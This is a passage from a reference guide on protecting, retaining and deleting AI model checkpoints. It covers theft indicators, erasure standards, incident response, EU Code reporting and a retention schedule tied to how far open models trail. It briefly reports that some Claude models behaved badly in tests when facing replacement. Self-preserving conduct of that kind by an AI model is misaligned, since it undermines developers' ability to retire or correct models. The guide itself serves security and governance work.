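| Someone read a checkpoint without an approved request | A maintenance job that nobody registered | Which account and machine read it, and whether the HSM released its key |
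| The HSM released more keys than the approved requests needed | A test restarted after a crash | The time and destination of each release |
| An unexplained transfer, a very long connection or a sudden rise in connections | A new backup schedule | The total sent, compared with the size of a compressed checkpoint |
| A registry entry has no owner | The owner left the company | Whether the former owner's accounts and permissions still work |
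| The access log has a gap | A full disk | Network and key records for the same period |
| The archive's software differs from the approved copy | An unrecorded update | Who changed it, and who approved the change |

An entry without an owner is the least alarming of these, but it means nobody will notice if the file's expiry date passes or its permissions expand. The keeper should suspend access until someone takes responsibility for the file.

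### Showing that a checkpoint is gone

The main American guidance on erasing data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition dates from September 2025. The July draft of that edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three methods. Clearing overwrites the parts of a drive that its user can reach. Purging makes the data unrecoverable even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying makes the data equally unrecoverable and leaves the drive unusable.

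Clearing may not be enough for the solid-state drives on an evaluation cluster. A drive can have 1,024 GB of physical storage but let its user reach only 900 GB, so old weights may survive in the rest. On cloud storage, where the developer cannot reach the physical drives, cryptographic erasure may be the only option. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it if the drive held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it did. They also advise against it when backup copies of the keys exist, unless the organisation is very confident about how it has managed them. NIST says the final edition clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable.

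The draft distinguishes verification, which checks that the erasure finished without errors, from validation, which checks that it removed the intended data. If a checkpoint's weights were split across eight drives, erasing only one drive perfectly would pass verification but fail validation. A certificate then records the drive's serial number, the method and tool, how someone verified the result, and that person's name and signature.

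When a keeper destroys a key instead, witnesses should watch the HSM erase it and the custodians destroy their shares. The keeper can then try every known way to restore the key and confirm that the checkpoint no longer opens.

None of this proves that no other copy exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining the original cannot show how many copies people have made. Logs help only if they cover every route, and no search can reach a disk that a former employee has kept. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly note that if an organisation loses track of some drives, its certificates show only that it erased the others. A keeper can honestly certify only that staff erased every registered copy and that a search with a known detection rate found no more.

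### The first hours after a suspected theft

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts preserving evidence first, before anyone settles on an explanation. That order is sensible for most suspicious events, but if a transfer is still running, staff have to stop it first. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief can copy a compressed trillion-parameter model in little more than an hour. Responders should disconnect the affected machine from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold the attacker's program and traces of any keys the program used.

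They can then work through five steps, several of them at the same time.

1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the access, key and network logs to storage that nobody can edit, before routine clean-up deletes them.
2. **Establish what the thief took.** List every checkpoint and key that the compromised account or machine could reach, and treat each as stolen until the evidence rules it out. The registry shows whether each file was encrypted and whether the model had refusal training.
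3. **Revoke access and keys.** Close the compromised accounts, replace their credentials, and stop the HSM from releasing the affected keys. Do not destroy those keys yet, because the keeper may need them to open the developer's own copy for testing.
4. **Assess what the stolen version can do.** Assume that the thief has no filters and can remove refusals. The Code has evaluators match the skill at elicitation of the people likely to misuse a model, so testers should fine-tune it as a capable thief would.
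5. **Warn the authorities.** At SL2, RAND already has developers report severe breaches to law enforcement, even if they only suspect one.

The fourth step can take too long if the keeper has not prepared, because a full evaluation can last weeks and the authorities need an estimate within days. The registry should therefore link each hazardous checkpoint to its latest test results, including results from tests without refusals.

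Fireworks AI took most of the usual security measures after the breaches described earlier. According to 林, the company replaced credentials, removed unnecessary permissions, isolated affected systems, informed the police and hired outside investigators. It began notifying customers the day after it discovered the first breach. Because the second breach came through a supplier, responders should also check every outside company connected to the archive.

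### The EU Code's reporting deadlines

Under the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, developers report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, unless circumstances are exceptional.

| Stage | Deadline | Contents |
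|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Five days after the developer learns of its model's involvement | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved and evidence of its role, the developer's response, and recommendations to the authorities |
| Updates | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | New information as it becomes available |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | All of the above, the root cause, and any related patterns such as near misses |

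The five days appear to include weekends, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere. A developer must report a theft it suspects is reasonably likely to have happened, so it should not wait for proof that the weights were taken. It can say in the report which facts it does not yet know. Under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and developers must keep their records of the incident for at least five years.

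The deadline starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so it cannot make up for slow detection. If someone later uses the stolen model to seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, a shorter deadline of two days applies to that disruption.

### What can still be done about a leaked file

A developer cannot recall a readable copy of a model. The file works without the developer's servers, and anyone who has it can make more copies. If one holder deletes the file or a court orders a website to remove it, the other copies still work, as Meta found with LLaMA.

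Removal requests are still worth making in the first days. Few people can store and run a trillion-parameter model on their own, so persuading the large hosting companies to refuse it can keep it from many less capable users. The developer can give those companies the file's hash and a set of questions whose answers help identify the model if someone offers it under another name. Removal requests will not affect criminals who already have a private copy.

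The developer can also reduce the harm the model could do. If the main danger is hacking, the developer can use its own copy to look for the software flaws a thief would find, and tell the companies able to fix them. If the danger is biological, it can tell health authorities and DNA synthesis companies what kinds of misuse to watch for. The developer should give these warnings privately at first, because a public announcement could help a thief find buyers. Once the file is freely available online, there is much less reason for secrecy.

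### Two imagined losses

In the first case, a courier loses a tape holding nine encrypted checkpoints. The keys are in the archive's HSM. In the second case, a tester leaves an unencrypted helpful-only model on an evaluation cluster. On Monday morning, staff discover that someone copied 500 GB from the cluster to an unknown server over the weekend.

| | Encrypted tape | Unencrypted helpful-only model |
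|---|---|---|
| What a thief can do now | Nothing useful without the keys | Run the model, which will answer harmful requests |
| Most urgent task | Confirm that no keys were on the tape and that nobody has stolen them | Disconnect the cluster and find out what else the intruder reached |
| Effect of destroying keys | Can make the lost tape permanently unreadable | None on the stolen copy |
| Testing the model's abilities | Can wait while the keys are safe | Starts the same day, from recorded results |
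| Warnings | Authorities, as a precaution | Police and government AI security bodies that day, and the AI Office by Saturday |

The keeper can use cryptographic erasure to make the lost tape permanently unreadable without getting it back, but can't do the same for the stolen model. The keeper reads the nine checkpoints from a second tape, which takes about 14 hours, encrypts them again with new data keys, and destroys every copy of the old keys. If the lost tape also held the wrapped data keys, the keeper has to move the archive's other files to a new master key and destroy the old one. Either method fails if someone has already copied the keys.

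It is debatable whether losing the tape counts as a serious breach under the Code, but reporting it is safer, particularly if the models have memorised personal data. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that in some jurisdictions, losing control of sensitive information is a data breach even if nobody reads it.

The 500 GB transfer matches the size of a compressed trillion-parameter checkpoint, so the staff should assume that the thief has a working copy of the helpful-only model. They should still replace every key and password that the cluster held, to protect the files that the thief has not yet taken. Since this model has no refusals for the thief to remove, the developer should send its first warnings on Monday, even if it has only last year's test results to base them on, and correct them as new results arrive.

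## Deciding which checkpoints to keep, and for how long

If the developer in the last example had deleted its helpful-only model after testing, nobody could have copied it from the cluster, but the developer would have had no model without refusals to give the next evaluator who needed one. Every checkpoint in an archive involves the same tradeoff, so people who agree about the risks can still disagree about what to delete.

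### Four positions

The simplest policy is to keep every checkpoint under the strongest protection available. The best argument for it is that nobody can predict which file a future investigation will need. An auditor today may want to know when during training a model learned to tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that more models now do this, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release. A developer that has already deleted its milestone checkpoints can't answer the auditor's question. Keeping everything under one rule also avoids mistakes in sorting files, and adding checkpoints to a vault that already holds the release model barely changes the chance of a theft. The main drawback is the inconvenience to researchers. If loading a harmless old milestone takes two approvals and a day's wait, they have a reason to keep their own copies, which are a greater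 risk than the vault.

A second policy keeps every checkpoint but matches its protection to what it can do. Guards, approvers and isolated machines are scarce, and they are wasted on a checkpoint weaker than a model anyone can download for free. The policy also gives researchers easier access to old files. However, it depends on test results. If the tests underestimate a checkpoint and copies leave the archive, tightening the rules later will not recover those copies.

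Others would destroy the most dangerous versions early, because a leak is permanent and becomes more likely the longer a file is kept. If the chance of a breach is 1 percent a year, a file kept for 20 years has an 18 percent chance of exposure, against 1 percent for one deleted after a year. Of the two most dangerous kinds of file, helpful-only models are easier to replace. The developer loses little by deleting one, but this does little to hinder a skilled thief, since both can make another from the release model. Checkpoints saved before dangerous knowledge was removed are much harder to replace, and deleting them prevents much more harm.

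The most radical policy is to delete the weights and keep only each checkpoint's hash, along with the code, data and settings needed to retrain it. A list of hashes is useless to a thief, takes up almost no space and still lets an auditor detect a substituted file.

An auditor may need to confirm that a file is the original, compare its recorded test results with those of other versions, or run a new test. The policies differ most on new tests.

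| Policy | Confirm the file | Use recorded results | Run a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, highest protection | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Keep everything, protect by capability | Yes | Yes | Yes, and quickly for old files |
| Destroy the most dangerous versions early | Only for the files that remain | Yes, if someone tested them first | Not on the versions that matter most for misuse |
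| Keep hashes and the means to recreate | Only if the recreated file is identical | Yes, if someone tested them first | Only after paying to retrain |

### Can a developer recreate a checkpoint?

Recreating a checkpoint exactly is possible in principle but very hard for a large run, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used in training, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum is rounded back down, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. The order of additions can change with the type of processor, the number of processors or the software version, and in some programs it changes from one run to the next. One different rounding soon spreads through the weights, and even a single changed bit produces a completely different hash.

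A developer that wants to recreate a checkpoint exactly has to plan for it before training. It must fix the order of operations, which can slow training, and record the random numbers, the order of the data and every restart and rollback. It must also keep the same kind of hardware and software available for years. With reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to save all of the model's answers, because the model learns from them.

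The computing cost depends on how much of the run has to be repeated. Suppose pretraining took 10^26 operations, and a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Repeating the whole run would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $140 million. With 20,000 processors, it would take nearly five months.

A developer that keeps some full training states can repeat less of the run to recreate a missing checkpoint. If it kept every tenth state from the ninety-milestone run, recreating one checkpoint would mean repeating an average of five intervals, at a cost of about $7.7 million. But the nine states would take up 126 TB, compared with 180 TB for the weights of all ninety milestones, so the policy would save only three tapes' worth of storage. It would also do little for security, because the nine states include the most capable one, and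 a thief who also took the code, data and settings would learn the developer's methods.

If an inexact copy's loss and test scores closely match the recorded ones, an auditor can still use it to study roughly when an ability appeared. The copy is much weaker evidence about a fault that arose by chance, such as an unusual tendency to deceive, because the fault may not have arisen in the second run. Hashes are therefore worth keeping for every checkpoint, including deleted ones, but for a large model they can't replace the weights.

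### What the EU Code exempts

The EU Code's safety chapter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to protecting checkpoints according to their capability, because its Commitment 6 exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are public. For other models, the security measures apply until the weights are public or "securely deleted". The glossary does not define "securely deleted", so a developer should keep the erasure records described earlier.

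The glossary's broad definition of "model", which includes helpful-only copies, does not apply to the exemption. In comparisons such as the one in Commitment 6, "model" means a single version, so the keeper has to compare each archived version with one particular open model. A helpful-only version needs its own comparison because, if the release model refused some of the questions, its results could understate the capabilities of both versions.

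It is unclear whether the open model has to be better overall or better at everything. The Code's recitals favour the second, stricter reading, because they call for the chapter to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing serious risks, and for precaution where the evidence is incomplete. On that reading, one open model that is better at hacking and another that is better at biology would not be enough.

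The Code also lets developers add protections in stages as a model's capabilities increase, so the first checkpoints of a run can have lighter protection than the last. The Code has no schedule for relaxing protection as a model ages, although each developer's security goal must take account of its models' current capabilities. The exemption applies either fully or not at all. A cautious organisation will want to reduce protection in steps, and may have other reasons to protect an exempt checkpoint, such as trade secrets or memorised personal data.

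### How far open models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that a public closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier, so open models were about three months behind.

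This lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open model appears. It was only 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Four other leading open models that Raschka lists were 71 to 175 days behind when released. In May, Epoch AI used a different index and found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

The estimated lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public ones, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be closer to the real difference in ability.

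In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI. The leading open model in that comparison was the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the shorter end of the July range for separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the longer end for complete attacks on a simulated network.

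The institute's newer results are similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds that the open model matched the closed one, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out about five months after the closed model's release.

### A frontier model from December 2026

Suppose a developer releases a model on 3 December 2026 that equals the best public models overall and at hacking. If open models keep trailing the best models by the same amount of time, they will match it overall in early March 2027 and at hacking in June or July. No comparable measurement exists for biology, and AISI warns that its hacking results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

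The keeper can relax limits on the model's use subject by subject. Protections against theft of the file have to stay until open models have caught up in every dangerous ability, because a thief gets all of the model's abilities at once. The last column adds an illustrative safety margin of three months.

| Protection | What open models must match first | Earliest date | With the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
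| Extra approval for general research queries | Overall ability | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| Isolated machines and extra approval for hacking tests | Hacking | June or July 2027 | September or October 2027 |
| Extra approval for biology tests | Dangerous biology | No date until someone measures the gap | No date |
| Offline storage, separate keys and limits on copying | Every dangerous ability | No date until someone measures biology, and not before June or July 2027 | Not before September or October 2027 |

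If tests showed that open models were nine months behind in dangerous biology, the date in the last row would move to September 2027, or December with the margin added.

It would be a mistake to relax the theft protections in March, when the model no longer led on an average score. For another three or four months, a thief who wanted to break into networks would still gain hacking ability that no open model offered. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind overall when its weights came out. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of a program through flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. The closed models most capable at hacking succeeded at an average of 20 with their filters switched off.

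Hacking ability can spread faster than overall ability. The American testing body CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, but about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. The keeper therefore has to measure each dangerous ability at every review instead of assuming that the same one will always lag.

The gap also depends partly on what open developers leave out of training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of the model's training before publishing its weights. On tasks that required writing a working attack on a known software flaw, a checkpoint trained without this removal solved 90.5 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the published version. A closed checkpoint could therefore equal Kimi K3.1 Pro overall and still be better at hacking. If open developers removed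 dangerous biology data more thoroughly, open models might never catch up on that subject, and a closed model that still had the knowledge would need protection indefinitely.

### Stronger models that nobody has released

The dates above do not apply to a model that is better than anything on the market, such as the prototype that OpenAI locked away after the Hugging Face break-in. Raschka's lag runs from the first public model to reach a given score, and he notes that developers may have reached it earlier in private. An unreleased model needs an additional term:

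time until protection can relax = lead over public models + lag of open models + safety margin

A model four months ahead of the public frontier at hacking would need 14 months of protection, counting a seven-month lag and a three-month margin. Protection that starts in December 2026 could relax in February 2028 at the earliest, if biology did not require longer. The lead is the least certain part of the sum because only the developer can measure it. The lag may also be longer than for a released model, since open developers can't study the answers of a model that only the company can query.

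Theft of an unreleased model would also take away time that defenders need. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Open models with a similar ability to build complete attacks appeared about five months later. A thief who had taken Mythos Preview on the first day would have had that ability before defenders could use their head start. Unreleased models should therefore get the strictest protection in the archive, and the archive's keeper should not set a date for relaxing it until a public model has similar abilities.

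### Can an old checkpoint become more dangerous?

People get better at using a checkpoint's weights even though the weights do not change in storage. An organization could test a checkpoint, find it weaker than an open model and relax its protection. Someone may later discover a method that brings out abilities the test missed.

This has already happened with the base model behind Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone who judged it by GLM-5.2's results in June 2026 would have underestimated it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months later, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself. In another test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working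 attacks, for about $1,000 each.

Simply giving a model more time to work can have a large effect. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figure rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers repeated its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens. The same study finds that the figure doubles about every 5.7 months among recent models. By that measure, the larger budget was worth

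log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months of progress.

Some of the increase may be luck, since the model retried only the tasks it had failed. Even so, a three-month margin would be far too small if the keeper had tested the archived checkpoint with a small budget and the open model with a large one.

The objection is weaker when the archived checkpoint and the open model it is compared with get the same treatment. The exemption depends on whether the checkpoint is better than the open model, and a new method that improves one will often improve the other. The keeper should therefore apply the best current methods to both, with equally generous budgets. A safety margin then covers the remaining uncertainty, such as the chance that a base model responds unusually well to further training. The Code already calls for such margins, to allow for under-elicitation and later improvements, when developers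 judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. It does not attach one to the exemption in Commitment 6, but a keeper can apply the same reasoning there.

Periodic retesting accounts for methods invented after the first test. Developers that follow the Code generally update their risk report for the most capable models on the market at least every six months, and the same interval would suit an archive. The keeper should also retest early if a new training method greatly improves a similar model. Each retest requires loading a dangerous file, so it makes sense to test only a few representative checkpoints. If the last pretraining checkpoint is weaker than an open model in every dangerous ability, the earlier ones from the same run probably are too, unless the developer changed the data partway through to remove something.

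Retesting can't reverse a mistake once copies have left the archive. Developers should therefore relax protection in stages, first making a checkpoint easier to query on their own machines and allowing people to take copies away only at the end.

### What developers have promised to preserve

Deleting some checkpoints would break a public promise. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. The document gives several reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. It also suggests, more speculatively, that models may have interests of their own.

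Anthropic's commitment clearly covers released models but doesn't mention most other checkpoints, including intermediate ones, base models and versions from before dangerous knowledge was removed. A helpful-only model that staff regularly use for testing might count as in "significant internal use", but Anthropic doesn't define the phrase. The company could therefore delete nearly all of a training run's checkpoints without breaking its commitment. The commitment also lasts only as long as the company does, so it doesn't settle who would control the weights after a bankruptcy.

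Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In November 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI laboratories, though other developers may have made similar promises since.

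A promise to keep a model for decades becomes easier to fulfil as open models overtake it. Keeping the model costs the most in the first year or two, when theft would do the most harm. After that, the developer mainly has to avoid losing the file.

### A retention schedule for one run

Setting each checkpoint's protection according to its capabilities works well for ordinary milestones, whose dangerous abilities open models will probably match within a year or two. A few hazardous checkpoints are better destroyed early, once auditors have finished with them. Every checkpoint should have a hash and recorded test results before anyone deletes it.

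Security alone is not a strong reason to delete ordinary milestones, since a thief who has the best one gains little additional ability from the others. But each file needs an owner, a registry entry and periodic review, and a complete series reveals more about how the developer trains its models. Keeping every tenth milestone out of ninety reduces this work and still lets an auditor tell when an ability appeared, to within about a ninth of the run. A developer that expects to need more precision could keep all ninety on tape.

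The hardest case is the file saved before dangerous knowledge was removed. In the earlier example with a strong safeguard, storing this file in the vault raised expected harm from 0.20 to 1.00 units a year. If offline storage with separate keys cut the chance of its theft to 0.1 percent a year, total expected harm would be about 0.30 units a year. That may be acceptable for the year or so in which auditors are likely to need the file, but it should not stay in the archive indefinitely just because nobody has decided to delete it.

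Three rules apply to every row of the table. If a file fits more than one row, the keeper follows the strictest one. A base model from before unlearning, for example, counts as a pre-removal checkpoint. Nobody may delete anything that an open audit, incident or legal case might need. Relaxing a file's protection requires the same two approvals as deleting it.

The schedule is this reference's own proposal, and neither RAND nor the EU has endorsed it. It assumes a trillion-parameter model at the public frontier, with ninety pretraining milestones. If an unreleased model were stronger than any public one, all its late checkpoints would get the protection listed in the pre-removal row.

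| Checkpoint | Keep it? | Form | Protection | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (first tenth) | Keep three of the nine and delete the rest once the run has passed its checks | Weights only, with hashes and test results for all nine | SL2 if tests show that an open model is better in every dangerous ability; otherwise SL3 | At the end of the run, then every two years |
| Late pretraining | Keep every tenth milestone, including the last | Weights only, on tape; delete training states once nobody needs them for recovery | SL3 until open models match every dangerous ability, plus a three-month margin; then SL2 | Every six months until protection relaxes, then every two years |
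| Base | Keep | Weights only, on tape | As for late pretraining, with tests that include new post-training | Every six months, and after any major advance in post-training |
| Helpful-only | Keep while the release model is on the market, then delete unless an approved project needs it | One encrypted copy of the weights and one backup | SL3 with SL4's limits on outgoing data, its own master key, and queries only on isolated machines | Every six months, with a decision to keep or delete when the release model retires |
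| Pre-removal | Keep for up to one year so that independent auditors can test it; then delete, unless open models already have the same knowledge or two senior executives approve a fixed extension | Weights only, on two tapes, with the key shares stored elsewhere | The strictest available, with SL4 as the aim, its own master key and no outside copies | Every six months, and as soon as the auditors finish |
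| Release | Keep permanently | Weights, hash, test results and the software needed to run it | At least SL3 until open models match every dangerous ability, plus a three-month margin; then SL2, with backups to prevent loss | Every six months until protection relaxes, then every two years |
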